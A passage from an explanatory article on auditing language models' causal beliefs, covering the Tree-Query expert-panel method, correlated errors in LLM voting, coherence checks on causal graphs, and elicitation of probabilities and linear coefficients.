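This treats the scores as probabilities, which they aren't. Suppose the panel votes "no" six times out of ten on whether diet affects weight loss, and ten times out of ten on whether weight loss affects diet, and the challenges change nothing. The denials have confidences of 0.2 and 1. The rule then produces an arrow from diet to weight loss with a confidence of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, although most votes were against it. That is higher than the 0.62 in the example where nine votes out of ten were in favour. An even split on the first question would give the arrow a confidence of 1.

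An auditor could discover this only from the log, which records each expert and its answer. There the auditor can tell an arrow the panel voted for from one the rule derived from two denials. But the experts give no reasons, so the log doesn't show why they voted that way. In the printed algorithm, the log also omits the counter-arguments.

### Diet and weight

The developers illustrate the method with diet and weight, adding other variables to the list to see how the answers change.

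| Variables listed with diet and weight | Confidence that diet affects weight | Confidence in confounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Exercise | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Exercise, family support | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Exercise, basal metabolic rate | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The developers conclude that exercise is a key confounder, that family support adds little, and that adjusting for exercise and basal metabolic rate (the energy the body uses at rest) effectively removes the remaining confounding. But they had no data, so they didn't adjust for anything and only changed the list of names in the prompt.

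Some of the pattern is still what we would expect from a model that understood the question. Once exercise is on the list, it is no longer a latent confounder, so the model should be less likely to answer that one exists. But a longer list might have the same effect regardless of what was added. Adding family support barely changed the score, which is some evidence against that explanation, but an obviously irrelevant variable, such as shoe size, would be a better test.

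The fall to 0.03 is harder to interpret. Under the formula, a firm "no, there is no latent confounder" would have a confidence near 1. So 0.03 could mean that the panel said "yes" but was almost evenly split, or that it firmly said "no" and someone subtracted its confidence from 1. Basal metabolic rate is also a poor confounder, because it depends heavily on body weight and so is partly an effect of the outcome.

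The first row also seems to conflict with the decision rule. If 0.67 is the confidence of a "yes" to the latent confounder question, then with any threshold up to 0.67 the rule would have returned a hidden common cause before considering the direction, despite the confidence of 0.98 that diet affects weight. The example has no independently established answer to compare with, so it shows how the method works but not how accurate it is.

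### Where the figure of 55 experts comes from

Tree-Query comes with an "identifiability theorem." In causal inference, an effect is usually identifiable when the available data and assumptions determine it, but here the word means that the verdict becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of experts grows.

The theorem assumes that each expert answers each question wrongly with a probability of at most α, which must be below one half, and that the experts' errors are independent. With m experts, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of a wrong majority to exp(−2m(0.5 − α)²). A verdict that depends on M questions can go wrong at any of them, so the chances add up to at most M times this amount. Therefore

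P(correct verdict) ≥ 1 − M × exp(−2m(0.5 − α)²).

For four questions, a 30% error rate and a target of 95%, the bound requires 4 × exp(−0.08m) to be at most 0.05. So m must be at least ln(80)/0.08 = 54.8, which means 55 experts. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the chance of error, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution shows that 29 independent experts would be enough. Ten variables make 45 pairs, so a 95% success rate still allows about two wrong verdicts per graph.

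The error rate must be below one half on every question, not just on average. A model that always answers 70% of causal questions correctly and always gets the harder 30% wrong has an average error rate of 30%, but asking it each question 55 times is no better than asking once. If it got the harder questions wrong only 60% of the time, voting would lower its accuracy, because the wrong answer would usually win on those questions. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports such a case on a 2025 mathematics competition, where taking the most common of five answers lowered a model's score from 70.0% to 56.7%, a difference of only four problems out of 30.

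### Experts that make the same mistakes

The assumption that the experts make independent errors is hard to defend when they are all the same model. If the model's training text often treats an association as an effect, the model may make that mistake both as the graph theorist and as the statistician.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula for how much this matters. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the share who are right is

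(p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If 55 independent experts are each right 70% of the time, the share who are right has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so a drop from 70% to below half is very unlikely. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two experts, the standard deviation is 21 points, and such a drop is not unusual. The 55 votes then average out noise only as well as 55/(1 + 54 × 0.2), or about 4.7, independent votes. Adding more experts hardly helps, since this number cannot exceed 1/0.2 = 5.

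The 4.7 describes the variance and doesn't directly give the majority's accuracy, which depends on how the errors arise. Suppose each question has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 30% and a spread that produces a correlation of 0.2. Then about 18% of questions have an error rate above one half, and on those the majority would be wrong even with an unlimited panel. A verdict that needs four correct answers would be correct well under 95% of the time.

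A correlation of 0.2 is realistic for a panel of several models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had five small models judge which of two responses was better. One of the five, Qwen2.5-7B, was also used with Tree-Query. Each model judged under two prompt styles, which made ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. Two judges using the same model shared more errors than judges using different models on some datasets, but not on others.

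The correlation may be much higher when one model plays several roles. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, prompted GPT-5.5 Chat as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and had each decide whether evidence supported a claim. The correlations between their errors were 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86. At those levels, 55 votes are equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.9 independent ones. The personas debated before giving their final verdicts, which may have made them more alike. The sceptic was the most independent, and its correlation with the advocate was only 0.29 on one dataset, so roles are of some use. But when Ji tried seven rewrites of the role prompts, 49 of 120 test items remained wrong under every version.

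Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Nine independent judges of that quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer, but when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so a unanimous log is weaker evidence than it looks.

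The contrary evidence in Nitarach's *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) doesn't hold up. He had one model attempt each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems eight times and put the answers to a vote. Mixing four strategy prompts gave scores of 38 to 40, compared with an average of 39.3 for one repeated prompt, so the variety had no detectable benefit. He argues that the errors were already uncorrelated, because every correlation he calculated was negative. But his formula gives exactly −1/(N − 1) for any N attempts that include both right and wrong answers, so the algebra guarantees a negative result. Mathematics also suits voting better than yes-or-no questions do, because wrong answers can scatter over many different numbers, while all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same.

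Correlated errors undermine the claim that Tree-Query converges on the truth, but they matter less when it is used to find out what a model believes. If every expert gives the same wrong answer about diet and weight loss, that answer is still fairly good evidence of the model's belief. Each extra vote takes the same compute for either purpose, though, and a few votes would usually be enough to reveal such a belief.

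### Results against a single prompt

The tests of Tree-Query used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In the baseline, the model received one prompt per pair of variables and gave a single answer, such as "X causes Y", "Y causes X" or "no direct causal relation". A second set of graphs, called the latent set, replaced each hidden confounder with a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects. The table gives structural Hamming distances, so lower is better.

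| Model | Standard set: single prompt | Standard set: Tree-Query | Latent set: single prompt | Latent set: Tree-Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 31.4 | 59.1 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.8 | 33.7 | 62.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5 | 38.9 | 67.8 | 46.2 |
| Mistral-8B | 62.1 | 40.7 | 69.2 | 48.5 |

These are large improvements, and they go against the benchmark by Babakov and colleagues, in which the methods with the most calls did worst. But it is hard to judge how good a distance of 31.4 is without knowing the size of the graphs. If they averaged fewer than 31 arrows, a blank graph would beat Tree-Query. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* shows why it helps to report the size. On the Cancer graph, which has only four arrows, it lists a distance of 4.0 for breadth-first expansion and 5.6 for a random graph. A blank graph would also score 4.

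It is also unclear what the distances add up. The developers took the standard graphs from Joris Mooij and colleagues, whose benchmark is best known as a collection of separate cause-effect pairs with one arrow each. If they used those pairs, a distance of 31.4 can't be the error on a single graph, yet they describe an improvement of roughly 20 edges "per graph".

They also ranked the verdicts by confidence and scored the ranking with NDCG, a measure that equals 1 when all the correct verdicts come first. Tree-Query scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on the standard set. The single prompt has no confidence scores, so its verdicts can't be ranked for comparison. A random ordering of 40 verdicts, half of them correct, would average about 0.79, so Tree-Query's scores are weak evidence that its more confident verdicts are more often right.

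### What caused the improvement?

Tree-Query differs from the baseline in several ways at once. It splits the question into parts, repeats each part and takes a vote, and uses far more computation. Suppose the panel has three experts and votes ten times before the challenges. One question then takes 3 calls for the first vote, 30 for the repeated votes, 30 to write the counter-arguments and 90 for the votes after them. That is 153 calls for one question and more than 600 for a pair, compared with one call for the baseline.

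Repeating a question and taking the majority answer can improve the same model without splitting the question. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72% to 77%. Voting accounted for most of the gains that other researchers had credited to debate between models.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares debate with a majority vote over independent answers from the same model, a kind of control that the Tree-Query experiment lacks. Across 23 small models, three rounds of debate among three copies of a model beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of the four tasks, but had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent answers. The tasks covered mathematics and general knowledge, so the result may not carry over to causal questions.

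The outcome also depends on how computation is matched. *PACE* (2026) describes a study of questions that require several linked facts. Debate beat a single model by 7.7 points when each system had 100 tokens to think with, but that budget cut the reasoning off before it finished. The lead was gone at 500 tokens, and the single model was ahead by 2 to 4 points at 1,000 tokens or more.

With Tree-Query, the distance falls by between 20.4 and 21.6 in all eight comparisons, although the models start from quite different levels. Better judgement would probably help some models more than others, so such a uniform gain looks more like the effect of something all the comparisons share, such as a stricter rule for drawing arrows. Pair questions tend to produce too many arrows, and Tree-Query's questions about independence and confounding give it two chances to reject an arrow before it asks about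 direction. Separate counts of missing and surplus arrows would test this explanation, but the Hamming distance adds them together. Part of the gain on the latent set has a simpler explanation, since the single prompt doesn't allow the answer that a hidden common cause links two variables and so loses a point for every two-headed arrow.

Two more comparisons would separate the explanations. The first is to ask the direct question as many times as Tree-Query calls the model, offer all four verdicts as options, and take a vote. If this did as well as the full method, the improvement would come from repetition and the extra option, and splitting the question would have added only the log. The second is to ask each of Tree-Query's questions only once. If this did well, the improvement would come from splitting the question, and auditing a pair would take about five calls instead of hundreds.

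## Do the answers about one set of variables fit together?

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition says that beliefs should not contradict one another. It is easier to apply to causal answers than to most others, because a causal graph limits which answers can be true together. An auditor can therefore find contradictions in a set of answers about diet and weight loss without knowing anything about nutrition.

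### Five checks that need no ground truth

| Check | Answers that fail it |
|---|---|
| The same question gets the same answer when repeated or reworded. | "Yes" to "does diet affect weight loss?" but "no" to "is weight loss affected by diet?" |
| In an acyclic graph, two variables cannot affect each other. | Exercise affects diet, and diet affects exercise. |
| No path of arrows returns to its start. | Exercise affects diet, diet affects weight loss, and weight loss affects exercise. |
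| An ancestor of an ancestor is an ancestor. | Exercise is an ancestor of diet, and diet of weight loss, but exercise is not an ancestor of weight loss. |
| Answers about independence match the graph. | The graph is exercise → diet → weight loss, but exercise still helps to predict weight loss among people with the same diet. |

The checks differ greatly in how many model calls they need. With ten variables, rewording every pair question takes another 45 calls. Looking for cycles takes no more calls, because a program can do it with the existing answers. Checking independence takes the most, because each of the 45 pairs may or may not be independent given any subset of the other eight variables, which makes 45 × 2⁸ = 11,520 questions.

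One question per pair of variables is enough for a spot check. If the graph has no arrow between the two, the auditor asks whether they are independent given the direct causes of whichever comes later in the causal order, and the answer should be yes. If there is an arrow, the auditor asks whether they are independent given the effect's other direct causes, and the answer should normally be no.

### Contradictions that are not errors

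The ancestry check is easy to misapply because direct causation is not transitive. In the chain exercise → diet → weight loss, a model is right to answer that each variable directly causes the next but exercise does not directly cause weight loss.

Questions about effects can mislead in a similar way. Pair prompts often ask whether changing one variable would change another, and the answer can be no even when the first is a causal ancestor of the second. For example, exercise burns energy but also makes people hungrier. If the extra eating exactly offset the energy burned, exercise would have no average effect on weight loss, despite the two causal paths between them.

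*Com²* (2025), a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, includes two other ways a chain can fail to carry an effect. In a threshold effect, the first event changes the second too little to cause the third. Eating a biscuit raises a person's calorie intake, and a higher intake leads to weight gain, but one biscuit doesn't make anyone noticeably heavier. In scene drift, the two links belong to different situations. Marathons make people hungry and hunger makes babies cry, but marathons don't make babies cry.

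Two variables can also affect each other over time. Exercise leads to weight loss, and losing weight makes exercise easier. There is no cycle if the variables have dates, because exercise in March affects weight in April, which affects exercise in May. But a question like "does weight loss affect exercise?" doesn't specify a period, so a "yes" in both directions may be a fair description of a feedback loop.

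### A clash worked through

Suppose a model gives the usual three arrows among exercise, diet and weight loss, including a direct one from diet to weight loss. Asked separately, it answers that diet and weight loss are independent given exercise. That second answer means

P(weight loss | diet, exercise) = P(weight loss | exercise).

This is false in the invented town from earlier, because 80% of the exercisers who ate well lost weight, compared with 50% of those who didn't eat well.

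Whether the two answers contradict each other depends on how we assume graphs relate to data. One standard assumption is the Markov condition, which *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* defines as every variable being independent of its non-descendants (the variables it doesn't affect) given its direct causes. Under this condition, a graph implies independences only if it has missing arrows. No arrow is missing here, so the two answers can both be true.

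The two answers cannot both be true if we also assume faithfulness. As *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) explains, faithfulness means that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. This graph implies none, so diet and weight loss cannot be independent given exercise.

A second invented town shows what faithfulness excludes. Add snacking to the list, and suppose the good diet leaves people hungry, so that 60% of those on it snack, compared with 20% of those on the bad diet. Among people who don't exercise, the chances of losing weight are:

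| | No snacking | Snacking |
|---|---|---|
| Good diet | 80% | 30% |
| Bad diet | 60% | 10% |

The good diet adds 20 points to the percentage of people who lose weight, whether or not they snack, so diet is a direct cause. But 50% of people lose weight on either the good diet (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%) or the bad one (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%). If exercise adds 10 points to each of these weight-loss rates, 60% of exercisers lose weight on either diet. So in this town, diet directly causes weight loss, yet the two are independent given exercise.

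Researchers usually assume faithfulness because such an exact balance would be a coincidence. If 55% of the people on the good diet snacked instead of 60%, 52.5% of them would lose weight and the independence would be gone. However, a language model may answer "independent" because of texts about studies that found no clear difference, and a rough balance is enough to produce such findings. Before recording an error, the auditor should therefore ask the model whether diet and weight loss are independent given both exercise and snacking. If the model's earlier answers reflect two opposing effects, it should now answer no. If it still answers yes, cancellation through snacking can't explain the clash.

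Some contradictions appear only when several answers are compared. In an example from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, education and race both affect occupation. Statistical tests found education and race independent, and also independent given occupation. Either result could be true alone. But two causes of the same effect become related among cases where the effect has the same value, as exercise and diet did among people who lost weight. Under faithfulness, both results can hold only if education or race is unrelated to occupation, and other tests contradicted that.

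The program described there treats acyclicity and d-separation as fixed rules and drops the least credible independence results until some graph fits the rest. Those results come from data, but an auditor could apply the same rules to a model's answers. The list of dropped answers would be at least as useful to the auditor as the graph.

### Active and passive questions about climate

Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, tested both rewording and direction. They started with 276 cause-effect pairs from arguments about climate change on Reddit and X, such as CO2 emissions and ocean acidification. Nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, wrote chains of intermediate steps between each cause and its effect, and the researchers split these chains into 83,688 links. For each link from A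 to B, they then asked four questions, to be answered only with yes or no:

1. Does A cause B?
2. Is B caused by A?
3. Does B cause A?
4. Is A caused by B?

The first two questions mean the same thing, and so do the last two. Allein and colleagues measured disagreement within each pair in two ways. Hamming distance is the share of links on which the two answers differ. Jaccard dissimilarity is the same share, counted only over links that got at least one "yes". On both measures, 0 means perfect agreement.

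Disagreement ranged across the models from 0.09 to 0.24 for the forward questions and from 0.25 to 0.51 for the reversed questions. The models also affirmed about half of the reversed links, although they had affirmed most of the same links forwards. Allein and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the order in which causes and effects usually appear in text. Other researchers have tested this explanation with word-order experiments.

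Part of the contrast between forward and reversed questions, however, may come from how often the models answered "yes". A model that answered "yes" at random 90% of the time would score 0.18 on both measures. One that answered "yes" at random half the time would score 0.5 on Hamming distance and 0.67 on Jaccard dissimilarity. So the low forward figures aren't strong evidence of a stable judgement, and the high reversed figures are partly what we should expect when a model affirms half the links. Each model also answered each question only once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the passive voice and how much was random variation.

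A "yes" in both directions can be correct. For example, melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, which causes warming and melts more ice. Allein and colleagues mention this loop and add that short labels such as "pollution" can refer to different things in each direction.

The researchers also compared the models' verdicts with human ones. A chain passed if every link got a "yes" forwards and a "no" backwards. They chose 18 chains written by o1 that the models had mostly passed and 18 that the models had mostly failed, and had four students judge each chain. The students' majority verdicts differed from the models' on half of the chains, as would be expected if the verdicts were unrelated. But the students hardly agreed with one another, so this comparison doesn't show whether they or the models were right.

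Nobody seems to have tested the models of 2026 on the reversed questions. The closest retest is *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026), which reworded logic questions. For the passive and similar surface changes, such as "is the ground made wet?" for "is the ground wet?", the models got both versions right in 94% to 99.7% of cases. This suggests that newer models handle simple rewording well. But it gives little evidence about how they handle causal direction, because these rewordings never swapped cause and effect, or about their stored beliefs, because many of the questions supplied their own premises.

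Rewordings that changed the logical form caused more errors. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of cases. Some failures were abstentions. When the larger GPT-5.4 reasoned at length, it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some". An audit should count abstentions separately from contradictions, because a model that abstains hasn't affirmed two incompatible claims.

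### Language models as independence testers

Independence questions first served to replace data in the PC algorithm, in *Large Language Models for Constrained-Based Causal Discovery* (Cohrs, Varando and colleagues, 2024). PC removes the link between any two variables that are independent given some set of the others, then looks for colliders. If A and C are both linked to B but not to each other, and B was not in the set that made A and C independent, both arrows must point into B. Further rules then direct as many of the remaining links as they can.

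Statistical tests normally provide the independence results. Cohrs and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether X is independent of Y given Z, ten times for each question, and took a vote. They also swapped X and Y, which shouldn't change the answer because independence is symmetric. GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict both ways in only 51% of cases. GPT-4 did so in 87%, but it answered "not independent" more than 70% of the time, which makes agreement more likely.

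Accuracy varied a lot between graphs. On Cancer, the graph with five variables, GPT-4 was right 72% of the time. By d-separation, 59 of the 80 possible independence statements about that graph are false, so answering "not independent" every time would score 74%. GPT-4 scored 81% on a graph about burglary alarms, but the prompt for that graph contained most of the information about how the variables were connected.

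On the alarm graph, PC recovered the right links even though some of the answers were wrong. A simpler case, with exercise, diet and weight loss, shows how this can happen. If the model's answers are all correct, PC keeps all three links but can't direct any of them. If the model wrongly answers that exercise and diet are independent, PC removes the link between them, treats weight loss as a collider, and correctly directs the other two links into it. More often, a wrong answer makes the graph worse. *CauTion* (2026) notes that errors in the first phase spread to the directions of the arrows. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), the original version of PC can also give different graphs when it processes the variables in a different order.

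It is better for an audit to elicit the graph and the independences separately and compare them, because a graph built from the independence answers can hide conflicts among them, much as breadth-first expansion hides cycles. It is also useful to keep the vote counts. Cohrs and colleagues asked whether summer rainfall in Denmark is independent of summer rainfall in the Mediterranean given the North Atlantic Oscillation (a pattern of air pressure), as the assumed graph implies. The verdict was "not independent" by 17 votes to 3, whereas the other verdicts of dependence for that graph were unanimous.

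Later studies ask a narrower question, whether a model respects a graph that the researchers supply. If two causes share an effect and have no other connection, learning about one should not change the estimate for the other while the effect is unknown. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) measures violations as

|P(cause 1 | cause 2 present) − P(cause 1 | cause 2 absent)|,

which should be zero. Most of the models came close, but a minority treated the causes as related, as people often do. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, found no violations in OpenAI's o3. Even here, a gap isn't always an error. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) points out that a model may use background knowledge to infer a connection between the causes that the prompt leaves out.

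*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) comes closer to checking a model's answers against its own graph. Qwen3.5-27B first wrote a graph from the premises of a problem and then answered a question about it. The graph passed validation in 81.3% of cases, and in those cases the answer agreed with it 98.7% of the time. But the model could consult its graph when it answered, so the result shows only that it can read a graph. It doesn't show that answers elicited separately would fit together.

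### Ranking the model's own reasons

A model's answers can also conflict over what would strengthen or weaken a causal link. *Nuance Matters* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls agreement on this "causal epistemic consistency" and tests 21 models for it on 1,970 cause-effect pairs, such as closer global economic integration and widening income gaps. For each pair, the model received one circumstance that supports the link and one that undermines it (a "defeater"), and wrote two stronger and two weaker versions of each. The resulting ten circumstances had an intended order, from the strongest defeater to the strongest supporter, and the same model then had to rank them.

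Cui and colleagues compared the two orders in three ways. The first, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The second is the share of supporter-defeater pairs in which the supporter ranks higher. The third measures how well supporters and defeaters form separate blocks in the ranking.

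GPT-4o ranked the supporter above the defeater 96.4% of the time. It did much worse within each group, putting about 66% of supporter pairs and 61% of defeater pairs in the intended order (τ = 0.32 and 0.23), where guessing would get 50%. Its τ for the whole list was 0.64, but a model that separated the two groups perfectly and ordered each at random would average 0.56 (25/45). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most consistent within groups (τ = 0.61 for supporters and 0.44 for defeaters), while the smallest Llama 2 and Gemma models were no better than random on any measure.

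The better models' answers were fairly consistent about whether a circumstance strengthens or weakens a causal claim, but much less consistent about how much. Some of the inconsistency may come from the task, which requires models to rank even circumstances that are about equally strong. The ranking test does not measure whether a model's numerical estimates of strength are consistent with each other. All 21 models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the ranking test on current ones.

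### Consistent and wrong

When two answers clash and the assumptions behind the check hold, at least one answer is wrong, or the questions didn't elicit a stable belief. The clash doesn't show which. If a model affirms that exercise affects diet and that diet affects exercise, the first answer may reflect a stable belief and the second a guess.

Passing the checks is harder to interpret. A model may have memorised a published graph, as GPT-4o evidently had with two in Babakov and colleagues' benchmark. Its answers can then fit together perfectly because the graph's author made the graph consistent, and the model might do much worse on a new list of variables from the same subject.

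Models can repeat wrong answers as consistently as right ones. He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, about the effects of 40 real policies, ten times under each of five prompts. One policy was a daycare's fine for late pickup, after which more parents came late. Taking the most common of the ten answers raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, so most errors recurred across repeats. He calls them "stable but incorrect causal beliefs", but "stable" is too strong. The models were right 80.8% of the time when asked a plain question, 95.5% when asked to think step by step, and 68.6% when cast as an experienced econometrician, so many answers that stayed the same across repeats changed with the prompt.

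Rewording is a stricter test than repetition, but wrong answers can pass it too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in many variants, with reordered options, paraphrases, translations and irrelevant additions. Answers that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency were wrong less often than the rest (5.8% compared with 33.7%), but they still included 60% of all the wrong answers. A filter with that threshold would therefore have approved most of the errors. The same can happen with causal questions. When Ding and Zhang asked a small model their questions in four answer formats, one of them in Chinese, it was right less than 40% of the time in every format.

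A uniform bias can also make answers consistent. According to *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), models tend to affirm causal links that don't exist, perhaps because writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" and rarely say that two events are unrelated. A model that answered "yes" to every causal question would pass the checks on rewording and ancestry but fail a check that reversed the question.

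A model with a different bias could pass all of these checks. For example, it could always answer that the alphabetically earlier variable directly causes the later one, and that no two variables are ever independent. Rewording the questions would not change its answers, and no pair would have arrows both ways. Arrows that follow alphabetical order cannot form a cycle, and every ancestor of an ancestor would also be an ancestor. The answers about independence would fit the graph too, because a graph with every possible arrow implies no independences. For the running example, the model would produce diet → exercise, diet → weight loss and exercise → weight loss, which is the original graph with one arrow reversed.

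## How strong does the model say an effect is, and do its numbers add up?

Yes-or-no answers constrain one another only loosely, so a model that drew every arrow in alphabetical order could pass the checks on them. Numerical answers constrain one another much more. For example, once a model has estimated how much exercise improves people's diets and how much diet affects weight loss, arithmetic determines how much exercise should affect weight loss through diet.

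### One variable and its causes at a time

Researchers usually elicit numbers by first fixing the graph and splitting it into pieces, each with one variable and its direct causes. The running example has three pieces: exercise on its own, diet with exercise as its cause, and weight loss with both as its causes. If the variables are yes-or-no, the model must supply seven probabilities. One is for exercising, two are for eating well (with and without exercise), and four are for losing weight under each combination of exercise and diet. Each extra cause doubles the number of probabilities needed for its effect, so a variable with ten causes needs 1,024.

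Measured quantities such as hours and kilograms allow a cheaper form, the linear equation:

weight lost = constant + b × hours of exercise + c × diet score

Each arrow then needs only one number, its coefficient. Here b is how many more kilograms people would lose if they exercised one more hour and kept the same diet. Using one number assumes that the extra hour leads to the same weight loss whatever people eat.

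*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) elicited probabilities from language models for 80 published Bayesian networks, on subjects from healthcare to finance. It compared asking for each outcome's probability in a separate call with asking for all of them in one list. Separate calls worked better for seven of the eight models. A likely reason is that a model writing a list bases each number partly on the ones before it.

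Separate answers may not add up to 100%, so the program rescales them. If a model put the chance of losing weight at 80% and the chance of not losing weight at 40%, the program would divide both by 1.2 and record 67% and 33%, so the record would no longer show the contradiction. *ANCHOR* (2026), another method that elicits probabilities for causal networks, similarly smooths all the answers before using them. That is sensible for someone who wants a working network, but an auditor should keep the raw numbers.

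### Coefficients without data

In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can supply coefficients without seeing any data. They tell the model to act as an expert, summarise the topic, and describe one variable and its direct causes, including units and permitted ranges. They then ask for a linear equation and a justification for each coefficient.

In one example, the variable is yearly income in units of $10,000, and its causes are age and home ownership. The model answered

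income = −10 + 1.5 × age + 8 × owner,

and described the implied raise of $15,000 per year of age as plausible. By this equation, an 18-year-old who rents earns $170,000 a year on average, and a 60-year-old homeowner earns $880,000.

A program calculates the lowest and highest values that each equation can produce. If they fall outside the permitted range, it sends the equation back with an error message. The income equation passes because the permitted range goes up to $5 million. The model needed four attempts at an equation about earthquakes, and its coefficient for magnitude fell from 0.12 to 0.07 over those attempts. The first attempt seems better evidence of what the model believed, since the later ones were partly responses to the error messages.

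Yamaoka and colleagues used seven published graphs and ran each of four models 25 times per graph, at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. They compared the coefficients with the published ones in four ways:

- The raw error is the square root of the summed squared differences. It depends heavily on units. On the credit card graph it was 148,085 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2,463 for Llama 3.1 8B, although Gemini did better on the other three measures.
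- The rescaled error first scales the coefficients for each variable so that their squares sum to 1, which leaves only their signs and relative sizes.
- A stricter version leaves out variables with a single cause, since rescaling reduces their coefficients to a plus or minus sign.
- The order count is the number of variables whose coefficients are in the right order.

The table gives the stricter rescaled error, for which 0 is perfect. Each variable can add at most 4 to its square.

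| Graph (number of variables) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle wasting (6) | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| Credit card spending (12) | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.55 | 1.96 |
| Food security (4) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Algae in lakes (9) | 0.51 | no usable equations | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Word learning (8) | 2.04 | 2.56 | 2.27 | 1.76 |
| Soil liquefaction (10) | 0.84 | 2.01 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
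| Stocks (13) | 1.01 | 1.59 | 0.93 | 1.18 (0.94 in the appendix) |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 each had the lowest error on three graphs. The study has no baseline, such as random or equal coefficients, so it is hard to judge how good these results are. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, so it may be able to achieve lower error than it did here.

On the food security graph, Llama 3.3 70B seems to have gotten the sign of one effect wrong in every run. Its error was 0.40 without the single-cause variables and 2.04 with them, which is exactly the difference that one wrong sign would make.

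GPT-5.4 had the best order count on four graphs and Gemini on three, including ties. But the order depends on units too. In the income equation, owning a home has a coefficient of 8 and a year of age has 1.5, but if age were measured in decades, its coefficient would be 15 and the order would reverse. The count also compares signed numbers, so a model that output −5 and 1 would get full credit if the true values were 1 and 5.

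### Changes that should make no difference

The muscle-wasting graph is about concentrations of substances in urine. Yamaoka and colleagues changed the unit from micromolar to nanomolar, which multiplies both sides of each equation by 1,000 and should leave the coefficients between the substances unchanged. GPT-5.4's raw error fell from 17.0 to 8.1, while the other models' errors changed much less. Yamaoka and colleagues suggest that larger numbers may allow more precision in text. For an audit, the improvement is a bad sign, because a model with a stable estimate of the relationship would have given the same coefficients both times.

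Another test told the model which causes affect one another. That shouldn't change a direct effect either, but Llama 3.1 8B's raw error on the word-learning graph fell from 35.9 to 1.6. On most graphs, though, the extra information made the estimates worse.

The researchers also added one false arrow at a time to the credit card graph, such as one from home ownership to card spending. A false arrow should have a coefficient of zero. The stricter rescaled error rose for three of the models, and Gemini's went from 1.00 to between 1.24 and 1.99. GPT-5.4's error fell with every false arrow, from 1.96 to as low as 0.90.

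The false arrows can't fully explain that improvement. Adding an arrow changes only the prompt for the variable it points to. The three arrows that helped most pointed to three different variables, and separately they cut GPT-5.4's squared error from 3.8 to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. Those reductions total more than twice the original 3.8 from all the variables combined. So if the program works as described, GPT-5.4 must have answered some unchanged prompts quite differently from one batch of runs to the next.

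### Seeing and doing in numbers

Even an accurate coefficient may not reflect a causal belief. The model's justification for its home ownership coefficient was that ownership "often serves as an indicator of greater financial stability". That is a reason to expect homeowners to earn more, but not to expect buying a home to raise anyone's income. The published graph contains the arrow from ownership to income, so the prompt encouraged this mistake.

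An auditor can test for such confusion with the adjustment formula, the sum that gave the effect of diet in the first invented town. Its general form, as Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, give it, is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, direct causes of x) × P(direct causes of x),

summed over the values of those causes. Suppose a model answers that 40% of the people in a new town exercise, and that dieters lose weight with probability 0.8 if they exercise and 0.5 if they don't. Exercise is the only direct cause of diet, so

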